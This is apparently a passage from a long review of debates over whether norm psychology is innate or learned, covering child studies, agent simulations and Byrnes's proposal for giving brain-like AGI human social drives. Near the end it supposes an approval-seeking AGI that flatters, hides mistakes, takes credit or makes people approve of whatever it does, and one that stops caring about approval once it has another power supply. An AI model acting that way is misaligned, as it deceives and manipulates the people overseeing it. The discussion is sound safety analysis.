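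Nichols explains the difference between moral and conventional rules by how much people agree about them. A child in Australia may at first think July is a winter month everywhere. When she hears people in films call it a summer month, she can conclude that it depends on where one lives. She can treat rules about marrying cousins the same way because she hears people disagree about them, but she seldom hears anyone defend stealing. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report experiments in which people used consensus to judge whether a moral claim is true for everyone.

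This may explain why participants in Bhubaneswar treated so few rules as conventional, if they seldom met anyone who rejected those rules. It only partly explains the answers of Orthodox Jewish children in the United States, who presumably knew that many of their neighbours ignored their religious rules. That knowledge would explain why they didn't apply the rules to everyone, but not why they thought no authority could change them, because disagreement over a rule needn't show a child who can change it.

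### What the rational learner starts with

Nichols's model has no mechanism specialised for morality, but it assumes inherited concepts such as agent, intention and cause. Without them, a child couldn't distinguish putting a brick on the floor from leaving it there. The learner also needs the idea of a rule. In the nursery example, the girl had both versions of the rule in mind before the teacher objected. The size principle helps her choose between them, but doesn't explain how she came to think of either.

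Nativists can also say that the model explains only a small part of what children learn. Besides simple prohibitions, children come to understand self-defence, honest mistakes, provocation, negligence and the duty to rescue. Nativists usually argue only that a child is unlikely to learn all this without inherited help. Showing that a rational learner could acquire one distinction doesn't answer that argument, though it makes that distinction a poor example of the poverty of the stimulus.

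### Artificial agents and taboos

Heyes mentions simulations in which simple associative learning produced infants' disputed preference for helpers.

Other simulations involve whole groups of learners. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) used agents that began without any concept of a norm or punishment. They received coloured pixels as input and learned by trial and error to move around, eat berries and fire a "punishing beam" at each other. Each berry was worth 4 points, but berries of one colour were poisonous and, 100 steps after being eaten, reduced the value of all further berries to 1 point. By then the agent had usually eaten many others, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the harm.

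In some groups, the poisonous berry was taboo, and any agent that ate one was marked, so that it appeared to the others in a different colour. Hitting any agent with the beam took 35 points from the target. The shooter lost 20 points if the target was unmarked and earned 15 if it was marked. Other groups had a second taboo, which the researchers call a "silly rule", on a harmless berry.

In the team's earlier paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. In the other groups, agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. Groups with the silly rule ate less poison than groups with one taboo because they had more offenders to practise on, and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence.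 But every punishment lowered the group's total score, so the silly rule raised that total only in the middle of training.

Compliance is easy to explain in this simulation once punishment is reliable. Ignoring the poison, an agent that gains 4 points from eating a taboo berry and loses 35 if it is hit should avoid the berry when the chance of being hit is above about 11%. Punishment is harder to explain, because the researchers decided which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for hitting offenders. They say this reward could represent either an intrinsic motive or an external benefit. A defender of the evolved account could therefore argue that the simulation starts with the motive to punish that genes are supposed to provide. It shows that agents can learn how to enforce a norm, but not that they can learn the motive to enforce it.

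These agents enforced norms in only one way, whereas human societies differ in how they expect people to respond to an offence. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls the informal rules for these responses "metanorms" and reports that people change how they punish after watching others punish.

The agents count as normative on Heyes's definition because they both comply and enforce. Monsó and Moore worry that a definition based on behaviour may include too much. They mention female fruit flies that watched other females mate and then preferred males of the same colour, which gave rise to local "traditions". Heyes can exclude the flies because nothing enforces their preference, but that reason doesn't exclude the agents. Anyone reluctant to call the agents normative probably thinks that following a norm requires some grasp of what the group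 expects.

### How much data does a learner need?

A learner can learn norms from much less experience if it starts with a list of possible rules. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes a learner that watched three experienced agents with different roles. It calculated how probable each possible norm was, given what the agents did. One such norm was that the cleaner had to clean a polluted river. The learner identified most of the agents' norms within 300 steps, while earlier systems that learned by trial and error had needed millions. When the agents happened never to enter a certain situation, it sometimes inferred a norm that none of them was following. Three-year-olds made a similar mistake when they defended an action they had seen a stranger do once.

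Children probably don't get enough feedback to learn norms as slowly as the trial-and-error systems do. Even a child corrected every ten minutes, twelve hours a day, would receive only about 79,000 corrections by age three. The comparison is rough, because Köster's agents also had to learn to see, move and aim, which a three-year-old can already do. But children must bring something that makes learning from other people faster. It could be specific to norms, such as a readiness to look for rules, or it could be memory, language and an understanding of people's goals, which help with learning any subject.

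### Language models

Language models can discuss what is allowed or forbidden, although their designers gave them no mechanism specialised for norms. They learn to predict text, much of which is what Heyes calls commentary. This shows that a general-purpose learner can pick up a great deal about norms from language alone. It is less clear whether a child could do the same with what she hears. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would hear about 22 million in three years, while developers train large models on trillions, more than 45,000 times as many.

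In other ways, the child has better data. She sees the face of the person who says "no", hears it just after grabbing something, and can grab again to find out whether the person meant it. Text leaves out much of this. We therefore can't infer from a model's success that children could learn norms from the words they hear, or from its failure that they need an inherited mechanism.

Models could also do well by recalling familiar norms, so some researchers test them on unfamiliar ones. *Reading the Room* (2026) concerns norms a model has to learn while in use, by noticing what a community disapproves of. This can be difficult because people often show disapproval by falling silent, avoiding someone or leaving them out, without saying which rule the person broke.

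*NormGym* (2026) tests norm learning with 50 invented norms in simulated communities. The norms govern access, procedures, coordination and the sharing of contested resources. A newcomer with its own task has to infer the local norm from other agents' behavior and from public sanctions against them or itself. Each instance of compliance rules out some possible norms, while a sanction directly shows that a particular move is forbidden.

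This resembles the experiments in which children watched an adult play an unfamiliar game, except that researchers control everything the language model has seen of the community, though not what it learned before. The community's norms are new to the model, but it has already been trained on vast amounts of text about rules, blame and punishment, so it is more like an adult who has moved abroad than like an infant. On Heyes's account, such an adult already has the norm gadget and only has to learn new content.

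May suggests that if artificial systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions children are in, this would be some evidence against Nichols. Researchers could create those conditions by training a model on recordings of what one child saw and heard. They could then train a second model on the same recordings with all commentary on what people must or may do removed, a deprivation no one could ethically impose on a child. If only the first model could learn invented norms, this would support Heyes's view that commentary builds the ability to think about norms. If both could, commentary would seem less important.

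### Knowing a norm and being moved by it

A tourist may know that people cover their heads in a temple, but cover her own only because a guard is watching. Likewise, a language model that correctly states a community's norm might ignore it when carrying out a task. Köster's agents, by contrast, avoid the forbidden berries without needing any idea of a rule.

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how intrinsic a motive is by how much a person's compliance depends on outside rewards. If the beam in Köster's simulation were switched off and the agents kept learning, they should return to the harmless taboo berry, which is worth 4 points like any other berry. Researchers could run a similar test with toddlers by praising one group for an arbitrary new action and giving another group a toy for it, then stopping the rewards and recording how long each group kept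 it up. If the praised children kept going much longer, even though both groups had valued their rewards equally, a general theory of reward would have to explain why approval has a more lasting effect.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes a different way sanctions could affect behaviour. In this theory, a person's mind continues patterns, somewhat as a language model continues a text. A sanction is information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more likely. If a girl hears that a boy got into trouble for sitting in the teacher's chair, she may sit somewhere else, though nobody has rewarded or punished her. The theory's proponents say that standard reinforcement learning has difficulty with such cases. Heyes would answer that watching what happens to others is also a form of reinforcement, but that answer fits this case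 less well because the girl only heard about the boy's trouble.

Heyes's account requires two kinds of learning, because a child first comes to like sharing and later learns the rule "we share". To model this, researchers could train a system first on approval and then on conversation. They could then test whether the rule leads the system to share in situations where it was never rewarded for sharing, and whether a system trained only on conversation does the same.

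## Whether "innate or learned" is a well-formed question

Nativists can explain most evidence that children learn about norms by saying that an inherited mechanism also needs experience. When young children show an ability early, Heyes can usually reply that they have already had time to learn it. If both sides can explain so much of the evidence against them, the question may be badly posed. Some philosophers and biologists think it is, because "innate" has no single meaning.

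### Properties that come apart

People who call a trait innate may mean that it is present at birth, that all normal members of the species have it, that it is hard to alter, that natural selection shaped it, or that it is not learned. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, examined 26 definitions based on ideas like these and found problems with every one. They argue that researchers have mostly assumed, without checking, that these properties occur together.

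Birdsong shows that a trait can be both universal and learned. In many species, every normal adult sings the same song, but each bird has learned it by listening to others. In other species, a young bird has to hear some song, though not necessarily its own species' song, before it can sing the right one. This bird also needs experience, but the tune may not come from anything it has heard.

The other properties do not always occur together either. Some learning happens before birth, while much sexual and parental behaviour appears only in adulthood. Babies reliably begin to smile in their fifth or sixth week, but other people and their culture then change how they smile. Many food preferences depend on early experience and are hard to change once they have formed.

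Natural selection can favour a skill that every individual has to learn. Ospreys take a long time to master catching live fish with their talons. Mameli and Bateson imagine a mutation that made some ospreys able or willing to learn this. If those birds ate better and left more offspring, the skill would be a genetic adaptation, although each osprey still had to learn it. Similarly, children might learn norm psychology from other people, while natural selection spread the genes that make them good at learning it.

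Selection can also act on inherited differences that are not genetic. If "innate" meant "shaped by Darwinian selection", Heyes's cognitive gadgets would count as innate, because she thinks cultural selection shaped them.

The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that the everyday idea of innateness mixes up three claims about a trait: that it develops whatever the environment, that it is typical of the species, and that it is what the organism is meant to have. Someone who finds evidence for one claim may then assume the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) describes an early complaint about this by the psychologist Knight Dunlap, who in 1919 criticised a writer for proposing an instinct for pugnacity and then concluding that there would always be wars. Evidence that natural selection shaped norm psychology would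 likewise not show that it is hard to change, or that children develop it without help.

### Attempts to repair the concept

The simplest fix is to define "innate" as "not learned". Mallon quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor as saying we have no other way to explain the word. But researchers disagree about what learning is. Suppose years of being smiled at have made a girl fond of sharing. She has learned this fondness if learning is any change that experience makes in the brain through the senses, but she may not have if learning means testing hypotheses.

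Ariew accepts that genes alone produce no trait, but thinks biologists can still make sense of innateness. He uses canalization, which the biologist Conrad Waddington defined as development's capacity to reach the same result despite some variation in where it starts and what happens on the way. For Ariew, a trait is innate if its development is insensitive to some range of environments.

It is hard to say which range of environments matters. A baby's limbs develop normally however much television the mother watches during pregnancy, but not if she takes the drug thalidomide. Limbs are therefore innate with respect to television but not thalidomide. Someone who already thinks limbs are innate will be tempted to exclude thalidomide from the range because of that belief.

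If innate traits are those that develop in all the environments to which humans are adapted, limbs rightly count as innate, but so do things that children plainly learn. Mameli and Bateson point out that children learn that water is a liquid in all but very abnormal environments. Norm psychology would also count as innate, even if children learned all of it, because children in every society receive approval and criticism they can learn from.

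The philosopher Richard Samuels proposes that a trait is innate if it is psychologically primitive and results from normal development. A trait is psychologically primitive if psychology cannot explain how someone acquired it, though biology might. On Heyes's account, a baby's liking for smiles could be primitive, but the rule "we share" could not, because children learn it through conversation. Requiring normal development excludes cases such as a personality change after a brain injury.

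Samuels acknowledges that he has not said what normal development is. Mameli and Bateson also object that the boundary of psychology is vague. If hearing any song at all triggered a bird's own song, Fodor would not count the process as psychological, but many behavioural biologists would. Similarly, if hearing any rule at all triggered the idea of obligation in children, researchers could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the idea was innate.

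Another way to repair the distinction uses the idea of inherited information. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, suggested asking how a trait comes to fit its environment. A woman who works with her hands gets calluses where her skin rubs, but ostriches are born with calluses where their legs will later press on the ground. Lorenz argued that the ostrich's genome must contain information about those pressure points, acquired through natural selection.

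Heyes uses a similar idea. According to *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology* (Nichols, Moll and Mackey, 2019), she holds that a factor carries information about how a trait develops only if Darwinian selection has made the two correlate. She can therefore say that children inherit information through culture as well as through genes.

This definition has trouble with genetic diseases, which people usually call innate even though selection did not favour the mutations because they cause disease. It also has trouble with experiences that do more than keep an animal alive while a trait develops but don't supply the information in the trait. This second problem is more relevant to norms. Mallard ducklings are better at recognising the call of adult mallards if they have heard their own calls inside the egg, although the two calls differ in many ways. Rough play might prepare children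 for norms in the same way, by getting them used to other people's objections before they can understand any rule.

### Which differences make a difference

Developmental systems theorists, such as Susan Oyama, have a more general objection. They think the causes of development cannot be divided into genetic and environmental ones, because each works through the other. In some species of turtle, eggs that incubate above about 30°C become female and cooler eggs become male, because temperature turns certain genes on and off. We therefore can't sensibly say how much of a turtle's sex comes from its genes and how much from the temperature.

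The psychologist Daniel Lehrman had made a related criticism of Lorenz in 1953. Lorenz and his colleagues raised animals without the chance to learn some behaviour and called the behaviour innate if it appeared anyway. Lehrman objected that if a bird raised without hearing its own species still sings the right song, this shows only that it did not need to hear that song. Other experiences might still have mattered. Likewise, if a child with almost no access to language kept and enforced norms, we would know that she could do so without much conversation, but she might still have learned from people's faces and from what they did to her.

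One can accept all this and still ask which differences in genes or experience change a trait. A turtle egg needs both nutrients and warmth, but a change in temperature can change the turtle's sex, while a lack of nutrients kills it. *Irretrievably confused?* (2009) uses such comparisons to define a trait as innate if the environment did not induce it. Whether the environment induced it depends on which alternatives one compares.

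An invented example shows what these comparisons can and cannot reveal. Suppose children have one of two genotypes, A or B, and grow up in homes where adults either often or seldom talk about rules. When the children are six, researchers ask them to explain 15 local rules. The table gives the average number each group can explain.

| | Little talk about rules | Much talk about rules |
|---|---|---|
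| Genotype A | 4 | 6 |
| Genotype B | 5 | 12 |

Genes and talk both clearly matter. Among children who hear a lot of talk, those with genotype B can explain six more rules than those with genotype A. Among children with genotype B, those who hear a lot of talk can explain seven more rules than those who hear little. Children with genotype B who hear a lot of talk can explain 12 rules in total. The two differences add up to 13, so they cannot be shares of that total. Among children who hear little talk, those with genotype B can explain only one more rule than those with genotype A. The size of each effect, like heritability, depends on which children are compared.

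The table doesn't show whether genotype B helps children learn norms in particular. Researchers could test this by also asking the children about local plants, in families that differed in how much they talked about plants. If genotype B gave the same advantage there, it probably helps children learn from conversation in general. If it helped only with rules, that would be evidence of something closer to a norm instinct.

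### Instinct or gadget as a false choice

Roige and Carruthers (2019), in *Cognitive instincts versus cognitive gadgets*, argue that Heyes herself poses the question badly because she compares her gadgets with instincts that genes fully specify. They say most nativists have for some years claimed only that people inherit partly specified learning systems, each of which develops further by learning about its own domain.

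A system of this kind for norms might make children ready to treat other people's actions as examples of rules, but need years of watching, correction and conversation before it worked as it does in adults. If so, the system would be both evolved and dependent on culture, and evidence that children learn from other people would not count against it. Marcus (2022), in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, similarly calls it a myth that the more people learn, the less they need anything innate.

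Heyes agrees that no trait comes from genes alone or from the environment alone. She uses "instinct" and "gadget" for the two ends of a continuum. A distinctively human mechanism is closer to the instinct end if selection among genetic variants did most to shape its distinctive features, and closer to the gadget end if selection among cultural variants did. She puts newborns' bias towards faces near the instinct end, and imitation and mindreading near the gadget end. She compares the instinct–gadget distinction to the one between living and dead, which is useful even though viruses are hard to classify.

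She also argues that researchers can study how much each factor contributes even when all of them are present. Flour and oven temperature both affect a cake, and a baker can find out how by adding more flour or by comparing cakes baked at 180°C and 200°C. She rejects the assumption, made without investigation, that genes, individual learning and culture contribute about equally to everything.

*Testing cognitive gadgets* (Heyes, 2019) replies to Roige and Carruthers. Heyes agrees with them that the crucial issues are the state from which development starts and the systems that make learning possible. She concedes that a theory of innate learning systems could probably accommodate all her evidence. This doesn't impress her, because people can adjust an informal theory to fit almost any data they already have, and she gives more weight to theories that predict something new. She would change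 her account given evidence that humans inherit specific predispositions to develop domain-specific mechanisms.

The baking comparison is a good answer to the claim that the contributions are too entangled to study. It is less effective against Roige and Carruthers, who can accept the experiments and still expect some of the inherited ingredients to be specific to norms. The comparison also doesn't show that one ingredient must matter most. In the invented table, the question of whether genes or talk contributed more to the 12 rules has no general answer.

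Heyes could reply that her continuum is about the history of a mechanism rather than its development in one child. For each feature of the mechanism, we can ask which kind of selection explains why it works well. That question is clearer, but the answer may differ between features. Genetic selection might explain why disapproval hurts, while cultural selection explains why people think of a duty as applying to anyone in a given position. We would then learn little from placing the whole mechanism at a single point on the continuum.

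Her demand for predictions seems fair, since a nativist who says only that some learning system is partly innate has not said what evidence would count against the claim. But nativists can be more specific. They could predict, for example, that children expect there to be a right way to do something unfamiliar before they have been corrected much, whereas Heyes would predict that they don't.

### The dispute restated

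The two accounts are easier to compare when each has to answer the same four questions.

| Question | Evolved account, as in Sripada and Stich's model | Heyes's gadget account |
|---|---|---|
| What biases do children start with? | Sensitivity to signs of a norm, and motives to comply and to punish | Attention to faces and voices, tolerance, and a liking for social rewards |
| What learning rules do they use? | A specialised process that works out what each norm requires | The same processes they use to learn about other things, and later a way of thinking about norms that they have built |
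| What input do they need? | Enough evidence to identify the local norms | Experience of how people react, and conversation that helps build the idea of a norm |
| Which selection process shaped each part? | Genetic selection shaped the mechanisms, and cultural selection shaped many of the norms | Genetic selection shaped the starting biases and general learning, and cultural selection shaped the specialised way of thinking |

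The accounts disagree about facts in each row. On starting biases, they disagree about whether any are specific to norms, and on learning rules, about whether a specialised process guides a child's earliest learning or the child has to build that process.

The question about input concerns what other people provide. BSPS's discussion of Heyes's book compares mental mechanisms to apps. Heyes thinks cultural learning installs them, whereas evolutionary psychologists think genes specify them and cultural learning only initialises them. If culture only initialises the norm app, societies should differ mainly in which norms they hold and how strictly they apply them, rather than in how they reason about obligation, where Heyes predicts differences.

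Other disagreements are about words. Suppose researchers found that children inherit an unusual alertness to disapproval, learn from it by ordinary reinforcement, and get the idea of obligation from conversation. Some nativists might call this a partly innate system for learning norms, while Heyes could call it a genetic starter kit and a gadget. If they accepted the same findings and the same history of selection, they would disagree only about the name. Calling norm psychology "innate" because every society has it, or "learned" because its content varies, is also a choice of words.

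Some apparent disagreements disappear once researchers say which age they are discussing. The philosophers Slobodan Perovic and Ljiljana Radenovic observe that many nativists study how a child's existing ways of thinking guide what she learns next, while their critics study how earlier experience helped form those ways of thinking. Both can be right about the same child. For example, earlier correction may have taught her to expect rules, and that expectation may now guide how she learns a new game.

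The question about selection is the hardest to answer because studies of children alone cannot settle it. Like the osprey's fishing, a skill that children learn entirely from other people could have spread because genes that helped them learn it spread. Two researchers could therefore agree completely about how people develop from birth to adulthood and still disagree about why they develop that way. To settle the disagreement, they would need evidence about the past, such as signs of selection on the genes involved or records of one way of thinking about obligation displacing another.

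## What a brain-like AGI would need built in

Someone who wants to build a machine that learns norms as people do needs to know what children start with and what other people have to supply, but not which kind of selection shaped human norm psychology. This matters for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (a system about as broadly capable as a person) that uses the human brain's main learning and motivation algorithms. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed what such a machine might have to copy from humans.

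### Two subsystems

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain. It starts life untrained, so a child has to learn about grandmothers, bricks and promises. Genes specify the circuits of the Steering Subsystem, which is mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and it triggers reactions such as flinching.

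The Steering Subsystem also sends the rewards and other signals that train the Learning Subsystem. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) quotes Byrnes's claim that all human goals ultimately come from these fairly simple inherited circuits. He thinks some of the circuits are social instincts, and that compassion, spite, the sense of justice and norm-following all depend on those instincts. People still learn the specific norms.

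Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises this division as a remarkable synthesis of research. Its writer was already sympathetic to the idea, and had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific targets for training different parts of the cortex. The division is hard to reconcile with Sripada and Stich's inherited mechanism for working out what a norm requires, because that mechanism would need to handle concepts like "guest" and "turn". Byrnes thinks such concepts exist only in the part of the brain that starts untrained.

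### How fixed circuits could respond to learned concepts

Suppose a girl hears that her teacher praised her drawing, and she feels pleased. Her thought depends on concepts of the teacher, the drawing and praise, which her brain stores as unlabelled patterns of activity. Genes can't specify which pattern means "my teacher is pleased with me", because she formed it during her life and another child's brain will have a different one. Yet if the pleasure comes from an inherited drive, a fixed circuit has to respond to that pattern. Byrnes calls this a symbol-grounding problem. He concedes that one could solve it by denying that the cortex starts untrained, but he thinks there is a better solution.

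Byrnes's solution begins with crude detectors in the Steering Subsystem. Some respond to shapes and movements typical of spiders, others to human faces, voices or ways of walking. Detecting a person triggers a "social attention reflex", which turns the girl's attention to that person and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own bodily feelings.

Other circuits learn to predict the Steering Subsystem's reactions from activity in the cortex, and these predictions can trigger the reactions. This is why a child who has been frightened by spiders becomes tense when someone says there is one behind her. Thinking about her teacher can likewise trigger the social attention reflex when he isn't there.

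The theory also needs a predictor that learns only while the girl is paying attention to her own bodily feelings. Byrnes calls it the "interoceptive concept finder" in the May 2026 revision of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. At those moments, the pattern in her cortex that stands for pleasure tends to occur with real pleasure, so the predictor learns to recognise that pattern.

When her teacher smiles at her, the reflex briefly disconnects her concepts of feelings from her own body, so they can respond to what she knows about him. Because she associates smiling with pleasure, his smile activates her concept of pleasure. The predictor recognises the pattern, and the reflex opens a gate that passes the signal on as information about somebody else. The predictor isn't learning at that moment, so it doesn't unlearn the pattern if she feels no pleasure herself. Her Steering Subsystem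 now has a signal that another person seems pleased, but no information about who he is or why he seems pleased.

On this account, social instincts can respond directly only to how other people seem to feel, not to what they see or believe. This is compatible with Heyes's view that children learn the concept of belief from conversation.

The girl must already have learned that smiling goes with pleasure. Byrnes suggests that she learns this by noticing herself smile when she is happy. But she feels her own smile and sees other people's, so she faces the correspondence problem again. Heyes's theory of imitation could explain how she matches them, since parents who smile back at a smiling baby would let her connect the feeling of a smile with the sight of one. If so, Byrnes's inherited circuit would depend on experience that other people provide.

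### From other people's feelings to approval

Byrnes thinks this signal feeds into a "compassion / spite circuit". A second signal tracks whether the girl regards the other person as a friend or an enemy. Her physiological arousal, or how alert and stirred up her body is, tracks how important the interaction feels. A simplified formula, which is not Byrnes's own, shows how these could combine:

reward = friendliness × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

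Let friendliness range from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and importance from 0 to 1. If a teacher she likes (1) matters a lot to her (0.8) and seems displeased (−0.5), her reward is −0.4. If a younger child she also likes matters little to her (0.1) and seems equally displeased, her reward is −0.05. If the displeased person is a rival (−1) who matters as much as the teacher, her reward is +0.4, so she enjoys the rival's displeasure.

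The same circuit could make the girl want approval. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes compassion as wanting someone to feel pleasure, and the desire for approval as wanting them to feel pleasure when they think about you. The circuit doesn't distinguish between the two. But the girl's social attention reflex is strongly triggered when people look at her or speak to her, and they are usually thinking about her then. So the circuit often rewards her when someone is pleased with her, and she learns to seek that. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward.

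### Following and enforcing norms

Suppose the teacher looks pleased when the girl puts the bricks away. She finds his pleasure rewarding and does it again to please him. Because her brain has learned to predict the reward, she can get a weaker version of it by imagining his reaction, so she may tidy up even when nobody is there. Byrnes guesses that people may imagine how they look to others as often as 10,000 times a day, and he thinks this is part of what we call pride.

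In simple models of reward learning, a learned liking for sharing fades once the hugs that rewarded it stop. Imagined approval could keep it going. Byrnes thinks such approval makes people at least slightly reluctant to break a norm in secret, but that they will often break it if they are confident of getting away with it.

Approval Reward also affects whose norms people adopt. A 13-year-old may copy 17-year-olds because their opinion feels important, and ignore 40-year-olds because theirs doesn't.

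Byrnes explains enforcement in a similar way. If the girl's friends admire honesty, she wants them to associate her with honesty. Telling the truth in front of them helps, and so does criticising a liar.

A reader objected that this works only if people already punish those who break norms the punishers care about. Otherwise nobody would take a woman's criticism of a liar as a sign that she valued honesty, so she couldn't expect approval for it. Approval could keep enforcement going but couldn't start it. Sympathy for victims might lead people to punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

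Byrnes welcomed the objection and proposed two stages. The first needs no norms. Suppose one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, and their parents will order only one. Each sister is making the other's evening worse, so each starts to treat the other as an enemy, and anger and punishment follow. In the second stage, everyone has noticed that people get angry with those who do things they dislike, so anger shows what a person values. A boy who admires someone for her loyalty can get angry with a disloyal classmate, even if the disloyalty did him no harm, because his anger shows her that he values loyalty too and he enjoys the thought of her approval.

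The reader found this plausible, provided that Byrnes could explain how people come to see someone as an enemy, which he admits he hasn't worked out in detail. The second stage also requires children to learn what anger reveals about a person before they enforce norms that don't affect them. German three-year-olds who correct a puppet have had time to learn this, but nobody has shown that they have learned it. If Byrnes is right, children should correct the puppet more often when someone they want to impress is watching. In one version of the experiment, many children looked to the experimenter before objecting. They may have wanted her approval, or they may only have wanted to see whether she would deal with the puppet herself.

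Heyes's account offers another way for enforcement to start. If children dislike surprises, they may be unfriendly to someone who does something unusual, even when he isn't in their way. Other people could then learn what the unfriendliness means, as in Byrnes's second stage.

### How speculative the circuits are

Byrnes is more confident about some parts of this theory than others. He calls the crude detectors, the basic predictors, and the division into two subsystems "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the proposal for reading other people's feelings. He calls his proposals for particular social instincts, including the circuit behind Approval Reward, "much more new and speculative" and "oversimplified at best".

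Nobody has identified the neurons he proposes for the friend-or-enemy signal. He can only guess where the social attention reflex is, probably somewhere in the hypothalamus. The May 2026 revision changed much of the explanation of how the brain reads other people's feelings, partly to correct errors.

Animal studies don't yet settle the matter. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they felt friendly towards. He notes that rats may just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, which wouldn't require the circuit he proposes. He suggests researchers first find the neurons that detect faces, then trace their connections and study the connected neurons one by one.

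### What each theory asks of a designer

Each of these theories implies something about what a designer would have to build into a brain-like AGI, though none is a set of instructions for building one.

| Theory | What the designer builds in | What the upbringing has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Sripada and Stich's evolved account | A mechanism that detects norms and works out what they require, a store for them, and motives to comply and to punish | Enough evidence to identify the local norms |
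| Heyes's gadget account | Attention to faces and voices, tolerance, a liking for social rewards, and powerful general learning and memory | People's reactions, and years of conversation with people who already think about norms |
| Byrnes's social drives | Detectors for people, circuits that respond to others' feelings, and general learning | People whose approval matters to the machine and whose norms are worth learning |

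Sripada and Stich leave open what counts as a sign of a norm, so a designer who followed their model would have to decide. In their model, the motive to comply with norms is separate from the motive to punish violators, so she could build in only the motive to comply. That might be wise if the machine were much more powerful than the people it could punish. But the machine would still learn harmful norms as readily as good ones.

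If Heyes is right, a brain-like AGI would need less programming and more teaching. *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a design close to her starter kit. It builds in face recognition, eye contact, gaze following, babbling, and attention to caregivers and voice-like sounds. But its social instincts don't include a liking for approval. Without that liking, the machine might watch its caregivers closely but not care what they thought of it.

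Byrnes suggests that designers work out how human social drives operate, edit them and install the result in an AGI. One obvious edit would be to make the AGI regard everyone as a friend, which would remove spite. It could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for his victims. But if the AGI uses its own feelings to read other people's, it may not recognise spite in others unless it has felt some itself. Byrnes thinks designers might therefore have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

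The desire for approval is a risky motive too. It leads people to help each other, but also to flatter, hide mistakes and take credit for other people's work. Byrnes adds that powerful people tend to surround themselves with those who approve of them. A powerful machine could do the same, or find ways to make people approve of whatever it did.

In a discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says he doesn't claim that giving an AGI Approval Reward is definitely a great plan. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* asks whether programmers could write the code, whether the world could withstand other, badly designed systems, and whether the result would be ethically acceptable. Instead of copying human drives, designers could build what *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* calls "controlled"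 AGI, where they decide specifically what the machine should try to do and choose its rewards to match.

### Byrnes's drives and Heyes's starter kit

Byrnes and Heyes developed their theories to answer different questions, so comparing Byrnes's drives with Heyes's starter kit is a matter of interpretation. Both theories combine inherited attention and motivation with general learning, and neither includes an inherited concept of a norm. Byrnes's detectors for faces and voices serve much the same function as the starter kit's attentional biases.

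The theories differ on what is rewarding. Heyes's starter kit includes a liking for smiles. Byrnes doubts that inherited responses to particular facial expressions explain much, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. In his theory, the reward comes from how another person seems to feel, which a child can judge from a smile, a tone of voice or a friend's report.

That requires more inherited machinery than Heyes proposes. But Byrnes thinks something like the circuit may exist even in rodents. If it does, evolution might only have had to strengthen it in humans, which would be a Small Ordinary change. If it evolved only in humans, it would be closer to a Big Special one, though still not specific to norms.

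The two theories could be compatible. Byrnes explains why a girl might care about approval, but wanting approval doesn't give her the idea that everyone at nursery ought to share. Heyes thinks children build that idea through conversation. A designer might need to build in the desire for approval and also give the AGI conversations to learn from.

Whether the liking for approval is innate or learned matters more for a machine than for a child. Suppose babies learn to like approval only because it comes with food, warmth and touch. A machine that got its electricity whatever people thought of it would have no similar reason to learn this. If it had to earn its electricity by pleasing people, it might stop caring about approval once it found another supply. A built-in drive for approval would not depend on how the machine got its electricity, though the machine might still satisfy that drive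 in ways its designers didn't want.

### Upbringing without the drives

Byrnes argues that simply raising an AGI in a loving human family would not make it safe. In the formula for reward learning, hugs raised the value of handing over a brick because the child liked hugs. If hugs are worth 0 to a machine, the value of handing over a brick stays at 0 however many hugs it gets.

The machine could still learn which actions lead to hugs and explain what its family approves of. It might share if that helped it get something it wanted, but have no reason to continue once sharing stopped helping. All three theories in the table imply that upbringing alone isn't enough, because each requires the learner to start with motives that make other people's reactions matter to it.

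Sociopathy may be a human parallel to an AGI without social drives, though an imperfect one, because such a machine would be missing more than a sociopath is. In comments on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes speculates that sociopaths get little reward from approval or from other people's happiness, though some have a strong drive for dominance. The study of 109 offenders found that psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the offenders could tell which acts would be wrong even without a rule. So people may understand norms well and still care little about them.

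Another reader cited Heyes's theory to suggest that children could absorb kindness from their culture without being rewarded for it, as they might absorb the assumption that hidden objects still exist. Byrnes replied that people choose whether to be kind based on what they want, and that no society is kind merely because cruelty has never occurred to anyone. This is a good reply to the reader but not an objection to Heyes, whose theory also starts with inherited social motives.

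### Absorbing norms without human-like drives

Language models are the strongest reason to doubt that a machine needs such drives. They learn a lot about norms by predicting text, and they often follow those norms. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes a dispute between people who expect powerful AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly and people who point out that neither humans nor language models generally behave that way. One commenter argued that developers are already building sophisticated systems that aren't ruthless.

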